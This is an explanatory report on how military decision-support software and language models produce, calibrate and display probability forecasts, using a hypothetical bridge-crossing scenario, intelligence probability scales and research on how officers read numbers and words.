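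A **statistical forecast** relates the present case to past ones. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) describes one that predicts whether deaths in a country's armed conflict over the next 30 days will exceed 130% of their recent level. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight learned from past cases, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The eleven inputs include recent deaths, the number of violent events and whether violence is rising, but not the country's name. The output can support only a claim about how often violence escalated after periods that were similar on those eleven measures.

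The raw output may still not be a usable probability. Nemkova wanted yes-or-no warnings, so she weighted the training to make the rare escalations count for as much as the common quiet months. This is reasonable for an alarm, but it inflates the model's scores. Escalation followed in about 18% of the training cases, yet with this weighting a case with no distinguishing features would score about 50%. Displaying that score as the probability of escalation would overstate the danger almost threefold.

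A **language model** writes "70%" the same way it writes any other text. The figure may match reality well, but it is not a count of runs or past cases, and rewording the question may change it. Nemkova also tested two older language models on the escalation question. Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries with little English-language news coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted that none of the 120 cases from four heavily covered countries would escalate, and so missed all five that did.

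That comparison was somewhat unfair to the language models. The regression had the recent death counts, while the models received only a country's name and the dates, which gave them little basis for telling one month from the next. But when Nemkova added three months of event counts to the prompts, both models' overall scores fell. Their answers looked like forecasts for a particular month but mostly depended on which country was named.

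### Chance and ignorance

The number mixes uncertainty about things that have not happened yet, such as a breakdown on the road, with uncertainty about things that are already settled but that the system has no information about, whichever process produced it. Statisticians call the first kind *aleatory* and the second *epistemic*.

Suppose the battalion either has orders to move or does not, and the system gives an 80% probability that it has them. With orders, it would arrive in time in 85% of cases, and without them in 10%. The overall figure is

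0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.70

One intercepted message could raise this 70% to 85% or cut it to 10%, so waiting an hour for the message might be very useful. If the battalion certainly had its orders and the 70% reflected only traffic and breakdowns, the screen would show the same number, but the officer would learn very little by waiting.

The 85% depends on assumptions about how fast the battalion drives and how often its vehicles fail. If those assumptions are wrong, the error does not show up in the calculation, so somebody has to compare the system's predictions with what happened.

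### Calibration and the Brier score

No single outcome can show that 70% was wrong. If the battalion stays where it is, that is what should happen three times in ten. A fair test needs many predictions, and the property to look for is calibration:

P(event happens | stated probability is p) = p, for every value of p the system uses

To measure departures from this, researchers sort predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In each bin they take the gap between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

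ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, p̄_b is the average stated probability in the bin, and ȳ_b is the share that came true. An ECE of 0.10 means the stated probabilities were off by about ten percentage points on average.

The **Brier score** measures overall accuracy. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome y as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

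Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, points out that always answering 50% gives a score of exactly 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

Take a system that gave 70% to each of 100 events, of which 55 happened. Its score is

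(55 × 0.30² + 45 × 0.70²) / 100 = 0.27

If it had given 55% each time, its score would have been

(55 × 0.45² + 45 × 0.55²) / 100 = 0.2475

So the system did worse than someone who answered 50% to everything. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, since with a calibrated system, 55 or fewer successes would occur in only about one in a thousand such sets of 100.

Relabelling this system's 70% as 55% could repair it, which is called recalibration. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent studies, cites a language model whose Brier score improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934 after recalibration. The review gives unrelated reasons to distrust the underlying test, but the technique is standard.

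Relabelling still would not make the system informative, because it would give the same 55% whether or not the enemy was about to move. A better system might give 90% to 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 20% to the other 50, of which 10 happen. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that separates the two qualities. The Brier score equals *reliability* (the squared gap between stated and actual frequencies) minus *resolution* (how far the system separates likely events from unlikely ones) plus *uncertainty* (how evenly the outcomes are split, which no forecaster can change).

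| What the system gives | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 55% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| 90% for half, 20% for the rest | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.2475 | 0.125 |

A large set of forecasts can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in one part. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million questions on four crowd-forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied, but in some highly consequential areas those probabilities were consistently too high or too low.

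### Plans with several steps

A probability attached to one event can make a whole plan look safer than it is. Take a plan to resupply the force at the bridge. The trucks must load on time, find the road open, get past the enemy's artillery, locate the force in the dark and bring the right ammunition. If each step has a 90% chance and the steps are independent, all five succeed with a probability of

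0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

The plan fails about two times in five, although every line on the screen reads 90%.

The steps of a plan are seldom independent. Suppose each of five steps has a 90% chance of success. If a single cause such as heavy rain spoils either all five or none, the plan also has a 90% chance. If the failures never coincide, its chance drops to 50%. Designers can avoid guessing how the failures are related by estimating each step's chance given that the earlier steps worked, because multiplying those figures gives the right answer whether or not the steps are connected. An officer shown five separate percentages needs to be told whether each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

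### Why a good record may not carry over to war

Calibration describes past predictions, so it helps with the next one only if the next one resembles them, and in war few past cases may be similar enough. If a perfectly calibrated system makes ten comparable predictions at 70%, five or fewer will come true about 15% of the time, so a result of five in ten is weak evidence about its calibration. Distinguishing a true 70% from a true 55% with reasonable confidence takes about 60 comparable cases, and few units will see that many.

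Acting on a prediction also makes it harder to check. If the officer blocks the bridge and the battalion turns away, nobody can tell whether the 70% was too high or the plan worked. Predictions can be scored cleanly only when the officer did nothing, and those may be the less threatening cases.

Conditions also change, as they did in the Air Force's missile test and when Maven had to recognise objects in snow. Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time overall and 30% or less in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, according to Air Force Times, so they describe a version of the software at least two years old. The Pentagon does not appear to have released newer figures.

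An average like 60% may not describe any actual situation. Suppose a quarter of the test pictures were taken in bad conditions, where accuracy was 30%. Accuracy in good conditions would then have to be 70% for the average to be 60%. The 84% for analysts is an average too. Analysts presumably also do worse in snow, so comparing their 84% with the software's 30% exaggerates the difference.

Recognition errors would also affect the prediction about the bridge. Suppose the chance of arrival is 70% if the vehicles in the image really are the battalion, and 10% if they are something else. The overall probability is then about 65% if the label has a 91% chance of being right, 46% if it has a 60% chance, and 28% if it has a 30% chance. Software that treats the label as certain will display 70% in all three cases.

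A system can label an object accurately when the commander needs to know something else. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, in which two men died and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press; the US military rejected his claim. Maven had apparently detected the vehicle correctly, but only the likelihood that the people inside were fighters could have justified firing, and Maven's accuracy at finding vehicles does not measure that. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate.

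Deception can make a machine's probabilities unreliable. The Air Force Times article also quotes Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who says automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because of camouflage. Decoys cause the opposite error, since a good dummy tank should get a high score. Past accuracy is also a less reliable guide than it is in weather forecasting, because an enemy, unlike the weather, can learn what the software looks for and make it wrong when that matters most. The enemy may even allow a long run of correct predictions first, so that people trust the software.

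### How well language models forecast

Language models are the newest source of probabilities, and most of the recent evidence on forecasting concerns them. Almost all of this evidence comes from civilian questions. Many of these are taken from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability.

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as very good human forecasters. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, worse than the 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.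 However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a contest with new human forecasts, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the margin had been about 20 points.

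Part of this success may depend on market prices, which a headquarters would not have for questions such as whether a battalion will reach a bridge. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that, of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August, 442 scored worse than the price they were given and none reliably beat it.

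Calibration has been weaker, and it matters more to someone reading a single percentage. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and found them systematically overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.120 to 0.395. The paper cites errors of roughly 0.03 to 0.05 for superforecasters, though on different questions. Only one model did better than assigning the same base rate to every question.

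Newer models with access to search did better in October 2026. Wang and colleagues asked the models 287 questions as of July 1 that year and let them read only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra had a calibration error of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 one of 0.110, although they were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of about 0.17 and 0.18. With so few questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of 0.05 or 0.06 by chance, so GPT-6 Astra's result is about as good as the test can detect. Claude Opus 5.5's error was about twice as large, a difference that a buyer comparing the two only on accuracy would have missed.

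In Wang and colleagues' test, searching for information improved every model's predictions overall, but on geopolitical questions it helped little or made them worse. The researchers suggest this is because coverage of unresolved crises is largely commentary and competing predictions. In some cases they traced in detail, models gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report than to a newer official statement, or applied a true fact about one case to a different one. Intelligence summaries contain many unofficial reports and facts about other cases, so a model that reads them could make the same errors.

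In the study of the Iran war, Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signalling among several actors. The bridge prediction involves both. It requires estimating how fast a battalion can drive 60 kilometres, which is a logistical question, and whether its commander will order it to move, which depends on intentions the enemy is trying to conceal.

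A newer model does not necessarily give better probabilities either. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search and no background information. On questions settled after the cutoff date they used, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for always giving the base rate. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1 overall, and much worse on 34 geopolitical questions, where it scored 0.229 against 0.102. These models are now well behind the best, and 34 questions are too few to rank them. But an upgrade that leaves the overall score almost unchanged could still change how well a model forecasts the subject an officer cares about.

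How a test is run also matters. Some researchers ask a model about past events and try to withhold the outcomes, which is quick, but information about the outcomes often leaks in. *AI forecasting in 2026* therefore gives more weight to live contests, where forecasters commit to a number before the event happens. Both kinds of test use public information about events weeks or months ahead, and the subjects of the questions are rarely trying to fool the forecaster. The tests are good evidence that a language model *can* produce well-calibrated probabilities, but weak evidence about a 12-hour prediction of a hostile unit's movements.

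### What record to show beside the number

The officer therefore needs the system's own record on predictions like the one on the screen. For the bridge, an invented but realistic version might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Ten or more armoured vehicles within 500 m of the bridge by 02:00, if our forces stay in place |
| Source of the 70% | Share of 1,000 simulation runs; vehicle labels treated as certain |
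| Past predictions of 65–75% | 40 ground movements within 12 hours; 23 happened (58%) |
| Same, with an image over 24 hours old | 6 predictions; 2 happened |
| Simple comparison | Enemy battalions in similar positions moved this far in 45% of cases |
| How collected | Live predictions by the current software version since March |

The 23 successes in 40 are fewer than the 28 expected at 70%. A calibrated system would do that badly only about 6% of the time, so the officer has some reason to read the 70% as nearer 60%. The record with old images is worse. Those six cases prove very little, but they are the ones most like tonight's, and the 40-case average would have hidden their lower success rate.

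Comparing the system with a simple forecast shows whether the software adds anything. If battalions in this position move 45% of the time anyway, the system should have a better Brier score than a forecaster who always gives 45% on the same cases. The software version matters because results from before an upgrade describe different software. The staff should also mark predictions that someone acted on, since a response such as blocking a bridge can change what the enemy does.

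To keep such a record, somebody has to check whether the battalion came and enter the answer after the staff has moved on to the next decision. The record has to include nights when nothing happened, because a log of only the dramatic cases would make the system look better or worse than it is. If the enemy is new or the model has just been updated, the entry for past predictions should read "none". The officer can still use the 70% to compare tonight with other nights on the same system, but has no evidence that such events will happen seven times in ten.

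## Putting probabilities into words, numbers and pictures

Even when 70% is the best estimate of a battalion's chance of reaching a bridge, the system's designers have to choose whether to display it as "likely", "70%", "7 in 10", a range or shading on a map. Officers who see the same estimate in different forms can judge the danger differently, and may then choose different plans.

### Kent and the "serious possibility"

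The best-known account of the problem comes from the CIA analyst Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 he and his colleagues wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

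Ten years later, a vague word affected the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan and gave it a "fair" chance of success. General David Gray, who led the review, had meant odds of about three to one against. According to a history of the invasion cited in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, 2018), Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

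Kent and a colleague tried to fix the meanings of probability phrases with a chart. Their first version had 11 phrases, but they decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions, and cut it to five. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They kept "possible", with no adjective, for events to which nobody could attach odds, a category that software has no equivalent for if it always returns a percentage.

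Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he calls the "poets", thought the chart gave ordinary language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent deplored this but admitted it was true.

### The official scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, now requires them to use a standard scale for expressing probabilities. Its Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets out seven bands: almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) and almost certain (95–99%).

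The British yardstick, in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), also has seven bands. They run from "remote chance" to "almost certain", with gaps of about five percentage points between most of them. The yardstick has no term for an even chance, and its nearest phrase, "realistic possibility", covers 40% to just under 50%. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces NATO's scale, which has only five bands.

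| Scale | Term for 70% | Term for 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Kent | Probable (63–87%) | Probably not (20–40%) |
| US | Likely (55–80%) | Unlikely (20–45%) |
| UK | Likely or probable (55–75%) | Unlikely (25–35%) |
| NATO | Likely (60–90%) | Unlikely (10–40%) |

The modern US, British and NATO scales use the same term for a 70% probability but different terms for 85%, which is "very likely" on the US scale, "highly likely" on the British scale and "likely" on the NATO scale. If a NATO assessment described an 85% threat as "likely", a British officer applying the British scale would think the probability was 75% at most.

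If the battalion has a 70% chance of coming, it has a 30% chance of staying away, which all three modern scales call "unlikely". Kent noticed that such words sound much more negative than a 30% chance deserves when the matter is important. An officer who reads that the battalion is unlikely to stay away may stop considering that possibility, even though Plan B does better if it happens.

### How differently people read "likely"

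Surveys since Kent's time have found the same disagreement among much larger groups. Collins's *Words of estimative probability* reports a survey that asked 1,700 people to put percentages on common phrases. For "likely", 90% of the answers fell between 55% and 90%. For "real possibility", 90% fell between 20% and 80%, the same range that Kent found among his colleagues. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz that the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran, which more than 5,000 people took. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", the official British term.

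An official table of definitions helps only if people look at it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public statements from real US intelligence reports, such as a warning that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" deteriorate. Participants estimated the lowest and highest probability the writers might have meant. The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the American directive's. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the directive means 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

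| What readers saw | Average overlap with the directive |
|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% |
| The word, with a link to the table | 39% |
| The word, with the range in a pop-up | 40% |
| The word, with the range printed beside it | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link opened the table. Readers also disagreed more about what "unlikely" meant than about what "likely" meant, which is another reason to be careful with the 30%.

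Mandel and Irwin tested whether a probability word such as "likely" adds anything to a numeric range. They gave 1,202 people an invented forecast about the survival of displaced civilians, using NATO's probability scale. People who saw only "60%–90%" understood the forecast as well as people who saw "likely" with the same range, and both groups did better than people who saw only the word. The range therefore provides most of the benefit, and the main reason for a designer to keep the word is custom.

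Words can also push the reader towards a decision. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working as when its effect was described as "quite uncertain", even though another group had assigned the two phrases the same probability.

Another approach is to fit the official probability bands to how people already use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) did this with intelligence analysts and found that readers understood the resulting scale better than the official ones. This brings the writer's meaning closer to the average reader's interpretation, but individual readers still differ from that average.

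### How likely, and how sure

Analysts distinguish the probability of an event from their *confidence* in that probability, meaning the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind it. The British system rates confidence as high, moderate or low on three criteria: the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the situation is.

Two forecasts can give the enemy battalion the same 70% chance of arriving but rest on different evidence. One uses an hour-old image and 200 comparable cases, and the enemy came in 140 of them. The other uses a 30-hour-old image and ten comparable cases, and the enemy came in seven. If five more cases are added to each record, and the enemy came in none of them, the first forecast falls to 68% (140/205). The second falls to 47% (7/15), which changes its wording from "likely" to "roughly even chance".

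An officer who must decide immediately can do little with the difference between the two bridge forecasts, because 70% is the best available estimate in both cases. President Obama was in a similar position before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60%, while other analysts put it at 40%. Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". But an officer who can wait an hour should treat the two forecasts differently, since a new image could easily overturn the weaker one.

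People often treat confidence and likelihood as the same thing, and official documents have encouraged them to. Wheaton's *Looking at the Fine Print* examines an American intelligence estimate on Iran that expresses "high confidence" in a judgement without giving its likelihood, so readers cannot tell whether the analysts meant 75% or 95%. The National Intelligence University lists the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. The American directive now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

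Software makes the confusion worse because engineers commonly use "confidence" for the score a model attaches to its output. A screen that reads "Confidence: 70%" could mean that the battalion will probably come, that the picture probably shows a tank, or that the evidence is fairly good. A clearer display would put the probability on one line and the state of the evidence on another, for example "Evidence: weak. Newest image 30 hours old."

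### Do numbers make people reckless?

Differences in how people read a probability matter most if they change decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials, most of them US officers at the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, or the naval equivalent. The officials read invented cases, including one in which ISIS holds three American aid workers and special forces have rehearsed a rescue. Some officials, chosen at random, read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that a rescue there was "very likely" to succeed. The rest read 65% and 80%. All then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the raid and for waiting for more information.

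In a group of 199 officials who read only this case, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The other 208 officials read about the raid, a drone strike and aid to local forces, each in an optimistic, neutral or pessimistic version. Their support for the neutral version of the raid was also lower with numbers, by 0.92 points. Across all their cases, however, support was only 0.10 points lower with numbers, which could easily be due to chance. Among 1,458 members of the public, it was 0.45 points lower, clearly more than chance would explain.

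The study does not establish why numbers made people more cautious. One plausible reason is that readers can multiply numbers but not words. A 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of then getting them out give a 52% chance of rescuing them, little better than a coin toss, but "likely" followed by "very likely" sounds much safer. The more cautious officials were not necessarily right, since the cases had no known outcome and people can also die because of a delay.

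The main objection to numbers is *false precision*. "70%" looks like a measurement, so people will trust it more than the evidence justifies. The British guidance gives this as its reason for using words. An article in The Cipher Brief, by a former analyst, goes further and proposes cutting the American bands from seven to four, arguing that no human or language model can forecast human behaviour to within five points. The US Defense Intelligence Agency printed percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, according to the CIA, but by 2015 it had told its analysts in a memorandum that it did not condone them.

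Contrary to the objection, Friedman and colleagues found that numbers either made the officials less keen to act and more interested in further information, or had no clear effect. Friedman's 2018 article uses a large set of geopolitical forecasts to test whether the extra detail is useful. Rounding the forecasts to the bands that probability words cover made them less accurate, so the finer distinctions had contained information.

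People can, however, estimate probabilities less accurately when they use numbers. In a second experiment by Friedman and colleagues, people estimated probabilities themselves, and those who used percentages gave extreme answers more often. Officials using percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those choosing from seven phrases. The least accurate people accounted for most of the gap, and there was no significant difference among the more accurate half. Training may help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

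Unlike an analyst, planning software has usually computed a number already. Replacing 71.4% with "likely" hides that number without improving the evidence. Rounding it to 70% removes the false precision, and a separate line on the evidence addresses the worry that a number looks more rigorous than it is. That worry keeps some force where nobody has tested the system, because then there is no reason to believe that events it rates at 70% happen more often than those it rates at 65%.

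### Ranges, frequencies and maps

Experiments on weather forecasts come closest to the officer's problem because people must act on a probability when both acting and not acting have drawbacks. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to run an imaginary road maintenance company and decide whether to pay for salt or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. People who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the forecast temperature. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions on its own, but people who saw both the advice and the probability did best. Showing an officer only "Plan A recommended" is similar to giving the advice alone.

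A **range**, such as "60–80%", shows that the estimate is rough, but readers need to know what the range represents. Savelli and Joslyn (2013) found that many people who saw a range for one forecast temperature mistook its ends for the day's high and low. An officer could similarly misread "60–80%" as a chance that rises from 60% to 80% during the night.

A **frequency**, such as "7 in 10", is easy to picture, which can make a risk feel larger. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused to discharge the patient when the risk of violence was given as a number of patients out of 100, compared with 21% when the same risk was given as a percentage. The display should state what the ten are, such as simulation runs or past battalions.

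**Shaded areas** on maps can mislead people. American hurricane forecasts show a cone that widens with time because forecasters become less sure of the storm's path. Ruginski, Boone and colleagues (2016) found that people tended to think the widening meant the storm was growing. If a planning map shaded all the places the battalion could be by 02:00, an officer might likewise think that the force was larger, or that the edge of the shading was safe to stand on.

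**Sampled outcomes** avoid some of this by showing several possible results, such as 20 tracks on a map or 20 dots on a timeline. In a game about when to leave for a bus, people who saw dots chose better than people who saw a single predicted arrival time (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018). However, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) found that people expected more damage at a place if a sampled hurricane track happened to cross it. On the planning map, a village under one of the 20 lines might get attention that an equally threatened neighbour does not.

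The participants in these studies were civilians, mostly making small decisions without time pressure, although other researchers have tested uncertainty displays on military operators. The civilian studies are better evidence of how people misread a format than of which format a headquarters should choose.

### When a language model writes the sentence

When a language model writes the summary on the officer's screen, it also writes the words around the probability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how such wording affects readers. The researchers asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were to be right, based only on its explanations. The researchers also recorded each model's internal probability for its answer, which participants never saw.

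They then took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one had received the higher probability. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was about 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities, but about 59% or 60% for the probabilities given by readers of the ordinary explanations. The explanations therefore left out information about the models' reliability that the internal probabilities contained.

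In a further experiment, the explanations opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied in length. Readers' trust closely followed how sure the explanation said it was. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer with no explanation, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the responses where the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers' judgements became noticeably more accurate.

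That improvement came from selecting among existing responses, and it did not help participants answer more questions correctly. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are now old, and the readers were not experts. But the effect of length depends more on the reader than on the model, and newer models easily write long, fluent explanations. A designer could guard against this effect by having ordinary code choose the probability phrase from the computed number and limiting the summary to a few lines.

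Models also have to interpret probability words when they read human reports. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) found that seven of ten models gave such words roughly the meanings people do. However, the models' readings depended more than people's did on whether the reader already took the statement to be true. A model summarising an analyst's report could therefore strengthen or weaken a "likely" without anyone noticing. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* recommends that Britain's intelligence assessment profession write standard terms for uncertainty in AI-assisted reports.

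### Three displays of the same 70%

The officer's screen could show the bridge forecast as "The battalion is likely to reach the bridge by 02:00." An officer who reads this may treat the arrival as settled and approve Plan A. One officer will take "likely" to mean 60% and another 85%, and neither has any reason to look for a newer image.

The forecast could also appear as "70% chance of arrival by 02:00. Evidence: weak, newest image 30 hours old." The officer can then weigh the 30% chance that the battalion won't arrive by that time, combine the figure with others, and ask whether a drone could photograph the road before the force has to leave.

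A third version is a timeline from 14:00 to 02:00 with 20 dots, each standing for an equally likely outcome. Fourteen dots fall before the deadline and six sit in a box marked "does not arrive". Suppose four of the fourteen fall before 17:00, the earliest that the blocking force could be in position. The officer may give too much weight to a single early dot, but can also see that the enemy gets there first in one case in five. The officer might then change Plan A, for example by sending a small party ahead at once, which neither the word nor the percentage would have prompted.

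## Explaining why one plan is recommended over another

To recommend one plan over another, the software needs estimates of how each plan would turn out and a rule for deciding which outcome is better. A forecast that the battalion will probably reach the bridge is not enough on its own. An officer may accept that forecast and still reject the recommended plan, so an explanation has to show both the predictions and the judgement about what matters.

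### Expected success and the switching point

In the bridge example, Plan A succeeds 80% of the time if the enemy comes and 50% if it doesn't. Plan B succeeds 30% and 75% of the time. With a 70% chance of arrival, the overall chances are

Plan A: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.71

Plan B: 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.435

A screen that shows only "Plan A 71%, Plan B 43.5%" is little help to an officer who doubts the 70%, because both totals depend on it. It is more useful to know how low the chance of arrival would have to be before Plan B became the better choice. If the enemy comes, Plan A is better by 50 percentage points. If it does not, Plan B is better by 25. Plan A's advantage is twice as large, so it only has to apply half as often. With p as the chance of arrival, the two plans are equal when

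0.80p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.30p + 0.75(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3

At this switching point both plans succeed 60% of the time. Above it Plan A is better, and below it Plan B is.

The officer now only has to judge whether the true chance of arrival could be as low as one in three, rather than whether 70% is correct, and evidence too rough to replace the 70% can help with that. In the invented track record given earlier, 58% of similar predictions came true, and enemy battalions in similar positions moved this far in 45% of cases. Both figures are well above one in three, so an officer who trusts either of them more than the 70% should still choose Plan A. But only two of the six predictions made with an image more than 24 hours old came true, which is exactly one in three. And if the vehicle label had only a 30% chance of being right, the chance of arrival would be about 28% and Plan B would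 be slightly better.

The other inputs have switching points too. If the chance that the enemy battalion arrives stays at 70%, Plan A's success rate when it does arrive could fall from 80% to about 41% before the two plans were equally likely to succeed overall. The calculation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the battalion is equally likely to come under either plan. But even if troops on the bridge deterred it completely, Plan A would succeed 50% of the time, against 43.5% for Plan B.

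Changing one input at a time can make a plan look safer than it is. Suppose the chance of arrival is really 45% and Plan A's success rate against the enemy is really 60%. Either error alone would leave Plan A clearly ahead, but both together would put Plan B ahead by less than one percentage point.

### What counts as a better outcome

So far the only aim has been success. Suppose Plan A would also cost eight casualties if the enemy comes and three if it does not, while Plan B would cost one either way. At a 70% chance of arrival, the expected casualties are 6.5 for Plan A and 1 for Plan B. The software could score each plan by taking its percentage chance of success and deducting some points for each expected casualty:

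| Points deducted per casualty | Plan A | Plan B | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 43.5 | Plan A |
| 3 | 51.5 | 40.5 | Plan A |
| 5 | 38.5 | 38.5 | Tie |
| 8 | 19 | 35.5 | Plan B |

The forecast, success rates and casualty estimates are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how much chance of success the commander would give up to avoid one casualty, a weight that better intelligence cannot determine.

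The weight also moves the switching point. At three points per casualty, the plans tie when the chance of arrival is 52% instead of 33%. An officer who believes the 45% figure should then choose Plan B, but should choose Plan A if only success counts. A switching point therefore means little unless the display also shows the objective used to calculate it.

The software can treat harm to civilians as a weight or as a limit. Suppose Plan A would probably bring shelling down on a village beside the bridge. With a weight, Plan A loses points but may still rank first if its military gain is large enough. With a limit, the software drops Plan A if the expected harm is too high, and the officer may see Plan B at the top of the list without learning that a limit ruled out Plan A. The display should therefore name any limit that eliminated a plan.

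A single score can contain a lot of judgement. *Requirements for Data Mining the Decision Space*, by Drury, Klein and colleagues, describes one for emergency responders deciding how many fire trucks to send to an explosion. It adds up the cost of sending the trucks, the property damage, the casualties and the cost of not having those trucks for the next emergency. It values deaths using insurers' actuarial tables. The paper recommends weighting and combining such components when there is a principled basis for it, and otherwise allows for plotting them separately.

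Separate figures are clearly better when there are only two plans, because the officer can compare "71% and 6.5 casualties" with "43.5% and 1 casualty" and weigh them personally. Nobody can do that for 300 options, so software that searches many plans needs weights to shorten the list. The commander should set those weights before the search, or at least see them next to the result.

### Asking for the alternative

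An officer who has read the scores may still want to know why the plan includes a particular step. A **contrastive explanation** answers "why this plan rather than that one?", and most questions about plans seem to take this form. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of plans for three problems and collected 168 questions. About 90% of these asked why the plan contained one specific decision instead of another. The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included a certain action at all.

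The study was designed for people who already understood the planning model, and an officer using a new system may not understand it. The same paper describes a project to automate drilling, in which users at first asked mainly about how the model worked. They began asking about particular actions once they trusted it.

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, propose answering contrastive questions ("why this action rather than that one?") by forcing the planner to accept the user's alternative, letting it plan again from there and comparing the two results. They reject answers such as "because it got me closer to the goal", which are true of almost any step.

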